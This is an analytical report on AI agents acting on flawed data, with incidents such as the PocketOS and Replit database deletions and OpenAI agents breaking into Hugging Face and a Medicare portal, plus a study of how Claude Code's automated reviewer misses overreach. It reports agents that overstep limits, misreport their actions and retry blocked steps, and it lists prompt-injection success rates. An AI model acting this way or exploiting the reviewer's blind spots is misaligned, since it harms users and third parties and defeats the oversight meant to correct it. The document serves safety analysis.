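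When data are missing or contradictory, the safest response is often to stop and ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models did so, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent had everything it needed and should have gone ahead. The other task differed in one detail that gave the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question. A model scored on a pair only if it got both tasks right, so it could not do well by always acting or always refusing.

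The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The models averaged about 56% when an essential tool failed and 51% when the user's instructions left out a necessary detail. They averaged only 28% when two sources contradicted each other, for example when a file was labeled 2024 but the official register listed it as 2025. Choosing at random would score no more than 25%. Most of the failures with contradictory sources came from agents that chose one source and carried on.

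The agents were no more careful in tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than in tasks that only required a report. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the former and 61.8% of the latter. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, so a person approving the cancellation would have had no warning from the agent beforehand.

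### Noticing an error without acting on it

In some tasks in Liu and colleagues' test, warning signs, such as a contradiction between two records, appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent received the warning sign in a tool result and went ahead anyway.

Yang and colleagues found written evidence of the same problem in two models whose full reasoning they could read. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the cases in which the model went on to use a wrong arithmetic result, and in 64% to 73% of those cases it also mentioned the correct value. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of final answers that used false content included a warning to the user. A supervisor who reads only the final answer would rarely learn that the agent had found a problem.

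Some agents damage good work after a false report that it is faulty. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests this with 365 tasks in six fields. In one example, an agent recognized that removing a setting would disable a website's secure connection. It looked for a replacement certificate and found none, but removed the setting anyway and caused an outage. Agents damaged work less often when they had saved evidence that it was correct. In the coffee example, a dated photograph of the full shelves might protect a correct record from a mistaken complaint.

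Even explicit errors don't always stop an agent. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collected cases in which coding agents submitted their work despite failed tests or error messages.

Simple instructions to check tool results have had mixed success. Kraishan told two models to check briefly whether each tool result was what they expected, and this did not significantly change how often they noticed errors. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The models then used 30.4% of the wrong arithmetic results, down from 40.2%, but still used 70.0% of the false search results, down from 75.4%. This second instruction may have worked better because it told the models what to do about a conflict.

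A check is useful only if it leads to a corrected result. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents that noticed a wrong value completed 65.5% of tasks correctly when they queried the original tool again, and 38.7% when they did not. Querying again may not account for the whole difference, because the agents that did so may also have been better at the tasks. They still failed about a third of their tasks, sometimes because they found the right information and then replaced it with an assumption or added claims that the data did not support.

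The agent's later report can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues' agents took the action and then claimed that they had not in 2.6% of the runs in which they should have held back. This is rare, but a supervisor who relied on the agent's account would not know there was anything to undo.

### Invented results, false memories and errors between agents

An agent can also create flawed data itself. In Gurram's study, agents reported a tool's result without having used any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the software around the model, which let the model write a tool call and a final answer at the same time, then accepted the answer without running the tool. A developer can fix this by requiring a real result first, so the rates may not apply to agents with better software.

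A false result does more damage once it enters an agent's memory. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a record of earlier steps that already contained a wrong value, which is similar to a corrupted short-term memory. In 99.6% of the runs where the agent did not notice the problem, the wrong value was still the latest one in the record. Long-term memory could carry such a value into later tasks, when the original source may no longer be available to check.

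Agents also pass errors to one another. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, an agent had to answer questions about a long document using a second agent's report. It used the report's false claims in 94.7% of cases, and in 91.9% of the cases where it could have answered correctly alone. Errors also combined when agents needed one tool to find a fact and another to calculate with it. Agents completed more than 98% of these tasks when both tools returned correct results, but only 20% to 26% when both were wrong.

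With more agents, a false claim can come to look like a shared conclusion. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines a false consensus as occurring when the share of agents relying on a false claim stays above a set level for several rounds of discussion. If ten agents agreed that coffee was running out after all reading the same record, or the first agent's note about it, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than a single reading, though it might reassure a manager.

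### Planted instructions and ordinary false facts

Flawed data can also contain instructions from an attacker, known as prompt injections. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs measured how often these attacks succeeded against Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of private data. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default.

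| Model and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with an automated reviewer | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with an automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access | 19.03% |

Zero successful attacks in 72 scenarios do not prove that the risk is zero, because that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios. Even a very low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.09% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success.

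Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, although it did not see the scenarios in advance. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model that was not in the comparison, which could have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage if they shared its weaknesses. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the web browser and did not test the protections in either company's browser tools. Soon afterward, OpenAI released a new version of its automated reviewer, which might have produced different results.

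These rates are weak evidence of how an agent would handle the wrong stock count. A planted instruction asks for something outside the user's task, such as sending a password to a stranger, so the agent or an automated reviewer can compare the request with the task and reject it. The number 12 contains no instruction, and ordering 1,188 bags is exactly what the manager wanted the agent to do when there are 12 on the shelf.

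In Trajectory Labs' evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 with an automated reviewer resisted every planted instruction, but in Yang and colleagues' search test the same model used about half of the plausible false results. The tasks and settings differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they show that a company cannot treat a model's resistance to prompt injection as evidence that it will spot a false fact.

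An attacker could exploit this by planting a false fact instead of an instruction. For example, a dishonest supplier might state in its catalog that a rival's coffee has been discontinued. The agent would then have an apparently good reason to buy from the dishonest supplier, and a manager who read the same catalog would probably approve the purchase.

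## Documented failures in trading, aviation and AI agents

Tests of agents end before anyone has to repair the damage, but records of real failures also show how long people took to notice a problem and whether their response helped. The most detailed records concern older automated systems, because regulators and accident investigators can demand documents that a company might prefer to keep private.

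### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program kept trading shares after filling customers' orders. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the company.

The program was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100. To know when to stop, it needed a count of the shares it had already traded. It lost that count through a series of small changes over nine years:

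1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the share count to an earlier point in the program. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete, and nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused the marker that had once switched on Power Peg.
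4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule that a second person should check.
5. On August 1, orders with the marker reached the eighth server and started the old code. Without the count, it sent order after order for shares that the customers already had.

Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. Without that information, the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

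Knight's staff had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, each naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Messages that arrive about once a minute and have never mattered before are easy to ignore, like the permission prompts that Salerno and colleagues' interviewees stopped reading.

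Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no alarm and did not display the limit, so staff had to remember it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If these positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second. No employee could have reacted that fast, but an automatic limit, which US trading rules already required, could have blocked further orders.

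Knight's employees noticed the problem early, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. They spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running the old code too, which made the problem worse.

If the losses had built up evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million, and disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million. The actual saving is uncertain because the failed repair changed the rate of loss and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares.

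The trading figures are about as reliable as such evidence gets, because exchanges record every trade. The SEC's conclusions about what would have prevented the failure are less certain. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC was also examining whether Knight's controls met a rule, and it did not determine in its order what the employees believed was happening.

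The same order describes a smaller failure that more closely resembles the coffee chain's wrong stock record. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend exercise. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still using that data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check for test data to a checklist. But it still had no way to test whether its other systems were relying on outdated data, and it did not consider how to stop erroneous orders whatever their source.

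### A false tweet about the White House

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on April 23, 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by roughly 1%, a paper loss of about $136 billion according to press reports. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story, and the index regained almost all of the loss within minutes.

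The speed of the fall doesn't prove that the cause was programs that read the news and trade on it. Such programs existed, and many commentators blamed them. But an average adult can read the 12-word message in about three seconds, so a trader at a screen could also have sold within the first half minute.

Other automated trading could have deepened the fall without reading the tweet. Some programs sell whenever a price drops below a set level. Others normally offer to buy and sell all day but withdraw their offers when prices move sharply, which leaves fewer buyers. To separate these effects, an investigator would need to know who placed each order and what triggered it. No public reconstruction of this kind seems to exist, so the evidence shows that false information moved the market, but not how much of the fall was due to automated trading.

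The recovery also didn't help investors whose shares had sold near the bottom. A trader could have avoided selling at that price by waiting for a second source, but waiting would have cost money if the report had been true. An agent that acts on news would face the same trade-off.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people: Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. In both, an automatic system acted repeatedly on a wrong reading from one sensor.

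The system, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can cause a stall. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. It adjusted the tail for up to about ten seconds at a time, and the pilots could interrupt it with a thumb switch. But five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS read the same sensor again, got another wrong value and pushed the nose down again.

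On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, about 12 minutes after takeoff. The pilots' repeated corrections did not help for long because the sensor reading was still wrong.

The pilots noticed almost immediately that something was wrong, but diagnosing it was harder. The wrong reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Meanwhile, the pilots had to recognize that the tail was moving when it should not, and cut its electric power with two switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals that the Lion Air pilots used.

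Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command within about four seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to these commands without simulating the sensor failure behind them. The test pilots were therefore not distracted by the other alarms that the failure would set off.

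People could sometimes stop MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They had help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the tail's electric power and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots, who knew about the first crash, cut the same power about 35 seconds after the first MCAS command, according to the preliminary accident report. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel that adjusts the tail by hand. Power to the tail came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff.

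Flight recorders make the sequence of commands unusually certain, but official inquiries can still disagree about causes. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the wrong sensor reading on Flight 302, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. Either way, comparing the plane's two sensors would have exposed the error. Boeing later made MCAS compare them and limited it to one nose-down push per event.

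MCAS followed a fixed rule, whereas an AI agent might recognize from other evidence that a reading made no sense. But developers can't rely on this, because the agents in Zhang and colleagues' test missed most plausible wrong values.

### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

There is less public evidence about failures of AI agents than about failures in trading and aviation, and most of it comes from the companies involved. An AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, on April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry). The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

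The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The volume the agent chose held the live database. Railway, the company that hosted it, deleted the volume after one valid request, in nine seconds by Crane's count.

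When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This fits the actions both companies describe, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The agent wrote it after the event, in answer to an upset user, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation even when it is wrong. Pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues also "remembered" signs that had never appeared. A log of what the agent read before the deletion would be better evidence.

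The agent also wrote that it had broken a written rule against destructive commands. As the agent quoted it, the rule was about commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, so deleting a storage volume violated the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording. Crane's broader argument, which doesn't depend on this detail, is that written instructions to a model are only advisory and the service receiving a request has to enforce the limits.

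Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the agent found a valid token and that nothing delayed the deletion, but the two accounts differ on several other points.

| | Crane (PocketOS) | Abdelwahab (Railway) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Every token carries full authority, and Railway gave no warning | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
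| Confirmation | One request deletes everything, with no check | The website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface did not |
| Backups | They disappeared with the volume, and the latest usable copy was three months old | Separate copies existed elsewhere, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Railway recovered all the data |

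The accounts differ on recovery because Crane wrote his before Railway had restored the database, when his customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. His description of that weekend can be accurate even though the loss turned out to be temporary. Anyone who read only his account would have thought three months of data were permanently lost.

The dispute over permissions is partly about what "narrower" means. Railway let users limit a token to one project or one environment. Crane also wanted to limit tokens by operation, so that a token for managing web addresses could not delete a database. If his web addresses and live database were in the same environment, a token limited to that environment would still have covered both. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion but might not have worked for the job he created it to do.

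Both men had reason to shift blame. Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's company, Railway, sells hosting. Their agreement on the main facts is therefore more convincing than either account alone, especially where Abdelwahab admits faults in Railway's product.

Nobody could have stopped the deletion by watching, because it took nine seconds, only long enough to read about 36 words, and the agent never asked for permission. A permission prompt would have helped only if it made the consequences clear. "Delete this volume?" would have sounded reasonable to someone who believed, as the agent apparently did, that the volume was part of the test system. Crane suggests requiring a person to type the volume's name, which would at least make them look at it.

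Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. That was too late because the deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletion requests from software, so someone who responded as quickly now would have almost the full 48 hours to undo the mistake.

Abdelwahab also argues that people handle mistakes better than agents do, because a person stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make the mistake worse. That is a fair description of many agent failures, but Knight's engineers also carried on and made things worse. Putting a person in charge of a repair is not enough if they are under pressure and don't know the cause.

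### Replit

In a similar case in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding service Replit's AI agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted a live database anyway. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

The agent's false report was a separate failure from the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have permanently lost data that could be recovered. The evidence comes mainly from Lemkin's public posts, though Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, apologized and promised to separate test databases from live ones. Without a full log, outsiders can't establish how quickly the agent acted or what it had read beforehand.

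### Hugging Face and Medicare: how long discovery took

In both the PocketOS and Replit incidents, the user knew about the damage soon after it happened. Discovery can take much longer when an agent affects someone outside the company that runs it, as it did in two 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

In July, OpenAI models under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to July 11 and reports that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible.

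OpenAI didn't know either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected it. On July 19, OpenAI found related activity in its systems and began revoking credentials. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke others, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

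The other incident began earlier, in June, but took longer to surface. OpenAI gave an internal model an ordinary research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. While looking for the answer, the model gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the official response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

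| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act | July 11 | June 18 in the US, June 19 in Australia |
| OpenAI recognizes what happened | July 20 | By August 12 |
| The affected organization learns of it | Detects the attack itself, before July 16 | September 11, when staff read OpenAI's email |
| The public learns of it | July 16, and of OpenAI's role on July 21 | September 24 |

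OpenAI took about nine days to connect its models to the July attack on Hugging Face and up to 55 days to record the June Medicare access. The main reason for the difference may be that Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it. Australian government systems detected nothing, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the Medicare access only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review older activity, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

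The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on the Australian east coast, which was late morning on a Thursday in San Francisco, so the hour at OpenAI's headquarters doesn't explain the lack of an immediate response. The scale of the work is a more likely reason. Information Age reports that the later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Reviewing one billion runs at 15 seconds each would take more than 2,000 people a year. Software presumably did most of the searching, and it can find only what someone has set it to look for or what it can flag as unusual.

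After the discovery, OpenAI waited about another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email came 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI sent it to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and it went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on September 15, four days after reading the message. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19.

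For most of this period, the portal had the same weakness and nobody at the agency knew. An outsider with worse intentions could also have found it. Detection is only part of the delay, because the people who can repair a problem also have to hear about it. In this case, each handover added days or weeks.

The first reports were also incomplete. In its September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. According to IT-Online, the company's later statement listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. In both statements, the company said the model had not accessed patients' records. On September 18, the agency still described the incident as having a "low impact". A supervisor who relies on the first report to decide how urgently to respond may be working from flawed data.

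In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response. But some of the later secrecy came from the Australian side. On September 18, the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Officials may want time to fix a weakness before criminals learn of it, but the delay also keeps other organizations from checking their own systems.

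The Hugging Face incident has better outside evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report from OpenAI and a separate 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, so they could check its account of that week but not whether similar things had happened earlier. The Medicare access in June fell outside the period.

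Hugging Face's account changed as well. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists a detailed reconstruction on July 27, later edits to the stated length of the attack and the description of the data, and a correction on July 30 about which outside parties were involved. Such changes are normal in an investigation, but they make reports from the first days poor evidence for details.

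### The cases compared

| Case | Input or assumption at fault | Time to harm | Detection delay | Could a person have stopped it? | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Missing count of shares already traded | Began at once, lasted 45 minutes | Short, but finding the cause took much longer | Yes, by reading the emails or disconnecting the router | Strong on trades and controls; a settled case |
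| False tweet | Planted news report | About three minutes | Minutes, until the denials | Individual traders could have waited, but nobody controlled the whole market | Good on prices, weak on who sold |
| 737 MAX | Wrong reading from one sensor | Crashes 12 and 6 minutes after takeoff | Seconds to notice, longer to diagnose | Yes, and one crew did, but the time was very short | Strong; flight recorders and official investigations |
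| PocketOS | Unchecked belief that a deletion would affect only a test system | Nine seconds | Under ten minutes | Not without a prompt or a delay | Moderate; two interested companies that agree on the main facts |
| Replit | No false input established; the agent ignored an instruction | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, if the deletion had needed approval | Weak; a customer's posts and the company's apology |
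| Hugging Face | No false input established; agents took unauthorized actions | Within days | About nine days at OpenAI, much less at Hugging Face | Yes, Hugging Face ended it | Fairly strong for one week; company reports and an outside analysis |
| Medicare portal | No false input established; an agent took unauthorized actions | About an hour | Up to 55 days at OpenAI; the agency never detected it | Only with live monitoring by either side | Moderate; official emails and OpenAI's statements |

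Detection delay alone is a poor guide to how severe a failure was. The pilots noticed the problem within seconds and still lost their aircraft, while PocketOS recovered its data after an unexpected deletion. The time a person has to intervene depends on how quickly the harm becomes irreversible, and finding the cause may take most of that time.

### Wrong data, broad permissions and bad choices

Flawed data are the clearest cause in the 737 MAX crashes, the false tweet and Knight's use of test data in 2011. MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it to, but the sensor reported the wrong angle. Checking a second source could have exposed the error in each case: the other sensor on the 737 MAX, the White House for the tweet, and a live price for Knight.

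Knight's larger failure in 2012 was partly a data problem, because the router lacked the share count, but mistakes in changing and installing software caused that gap. An automated check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have detected the symptom, which was thousands of trades for each customer order. A second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure by catching the installation mistake.

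The PocketOS case is harder to classify because any of several changes might have prevented the loss. If the agent had correctly identified the volume as holding the live database, it might have left the volume alone. If its token had allowed only changes to web addresses, the request would have failed despite the agent's mistake. If it had asked Crane, he could have refused. Calling the case only a data failure or a permission failure would therefore leave out some of the remedies.

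In the Replit case, the agent disobeyed a clear instruction and had enough access to carry out the deletion. In the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, OpenAI's agents took actions the company had not intended, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that a false record caused them. More accurate data would not have prevented those actions. The spending question in the Medicare case was harmless, and the agent could have answered it from published statistics or reported that it could not find the figure.

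None of the four AI agent cases therefore fully matches the chain described earlier, in which an agent reads a wrong stock count and does exactly what its manager wants. This does not show that such failures are rare, because they are less likely to be reported. A deleted database or a break-in makes news because the action itself looks wrong, but an unnecessary order for 1,188 bags of coffee looks like an ordinary business mistake. The company may blame the warehouse without recording that an agent placed the order.

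### What selected failures cannot show

Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, a post on a developer's blog, counts four deletions of live systems in ten months, including those at PocketOS and Replit. The post isn't a systematic survey, and companies have little reason to publicize such failures. If the public hears of only one in 100, the true count is 400. Even a complete count would not give a failure rate without the number of tasks in which agents could have caused similar damage, which nobody has published. Four failures would be a rate of one in 1,000 if there were 4,000 such tasks, but one in a million if there were 4 million.

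Published failures also can't show how often human approval works, because a person who refuses a dangerous request has little reason to write about it when nothing happens. They can't provide a typical detection delay either, because undiscovered failures have no discovery date. Any such failures are missing from this list, as the Medicare access would have been from one made in July 2026.

The older cases have a similar bias. Investigators spend years on an air crash and publish hundreds of pages, but a trading program that sends ten wrong orders may lead only to a phone call. People designing safeguards can learn from the documented cases how certain failures happened, but not whether a nine-second deletion is more common than a slow corruption of records.

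A company could estimate how often its agents cause harm by reviewing a random sample of their runs and publishing both the number reviewed and the number that caused harm. Even if reviewers found no harm in 3,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in a million, they would need about 3 million harmless runs. At 15 seconds each, reviewing them would take 12,500 hours, or more than six people working for a year. Fifteen seconds would probably not be enough for a reviewer to notice that a run beginning with a routine question about medicine spending had ended inside a government server.

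## Automated reviewers in place of human approval: how they work and how they test

A model can check an agent's action in seconds and doesn't tire as requests accumulate, so developers have begun using automated reviewers in place of the person who clicks "approve". The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates and outside researchers have tested it.

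### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the reviewer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic's agent can read and search files without review, because neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, on the assumption that developers keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes later. The reviewer handles most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and work the agent delegates to other agents.

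A reviewed action goes through up to four steps:

1. A fast check answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately.
2. If the fast check flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
3. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of getting around the block.
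4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over approvals. If the agent is running unattended from a script, the session ends.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because attackers can plant instructions in them. A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach.

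This makes the reviewer harder to manipulate but leaves it with less evidence. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. In the coffee chain, such a reviewer would read "keep 1,200 bags in stock" and "order 1,188 bags" but not the stock record, so it might object to the size of the order but could not compare the record with yesterday's count. By August, Anthropic had given the reviewer a little more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

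### What the second check gains and loses

Anthropic's March 2026 results show how each check affects false alarms and the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer allows.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

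The second check examines only actions the first one flagged, so it can cancel a block but never add one. This reduces false alarms and increases misses. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones, and the rates for real actions apply.

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 850 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
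| Dangerous actions allowed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Blocks that stop something dangerous | About 1 in 92 | About 1 in 6 |

The second check avoids 810 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. If that action deletes the only copy of a database, the trade is bad. But users who faced 850 needless blocks might turn the reviewer off, and then all ten dangerous actions would run.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from 52 cases, of which the reviewer missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so in the example the reviewer could miss one to three of the ten dangerous actions. The 6.6% for the first check isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, which suggests Anthropic averaged several runs or weighted the cases.

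The interval also doesn't account for how Anthropic found the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged one afterward. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may be worse at catching.

The false alarm rate may not apply to other companies, because it comes from Anthropic's staff. By default, the reviewer treats a company's cloud storage and internal services as untrusted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) notes that the reviewer may therefore block routine work until an administrator lists them as trusted.

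Even a low false alarm rate produces frequent blocks over a long session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block even if every action were harmless.

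The limit of three blocks in a row doesn't guarantee that a person will review a persistent agent's actions. If an agent tried the same overreach in three ways, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43%. The real figure could be lower, because the reviewer would probably judge similar attempts similarly.

### Mistaking a request for consent

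In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Similarly, if the shop's manager told her agent to sort out the milk order, a reviewer could wrongly treat that as permission to cancel the contract with the dairy.

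Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent also blocks actions that users want. When Anthropic withheld all the user's messages, the reviewer caught the most overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The reviewer may allow almost any action once it concludes that the user has consented. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unnecessary access such defenses leave open, found that auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction came from the user's own message. Allowing the action is often correct, since users are entitled to take risks with their own files. Anthropic has since added rules listing actions the reviewer should never approve, even if the user requests them, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

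In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the most demanding test of consent, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete files or branches (separate lines of work on the same code). Many requests were vague, and there were always similar items nearby that the agent had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 went beyond what the user had authorized.

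| | Overreach allowed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 actions that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

The reviewer blocked 30% of the overreaching actions it checked and 32% of the legitimate ones, so it barely distinguished between them on these tasks. Repeated attempts inflated the 32% figure somewhat, because when a restart was blocked, the agent often retried it one service at a time.

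Another 51 cases of overreach were edits to files inside the project, and such edits are not reviewed. When the agent couldn't find the command it needed, it often changed a record file directly. Ji and colleagues' simulated environment may have made this more common than it is in practice, but some real projects also keep settings for live systems in ordinary files. Restoring such a file later doesn't help if the change has already taken effect.

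Ji and colleagues say their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. They tested one agent model in April 2026, once per request, and used another Claude model to label the actions. A person who checked 50 of those labels agreed with 44. Still, the test covers a common kind of request. Anthropic lists an agent guessing which job to cancel among the actions auto mode blocks, but in Ji and colleagues' job-cancellation tasks, the reviewer and the file exemption together let through 17 of 32 cases of overreach.

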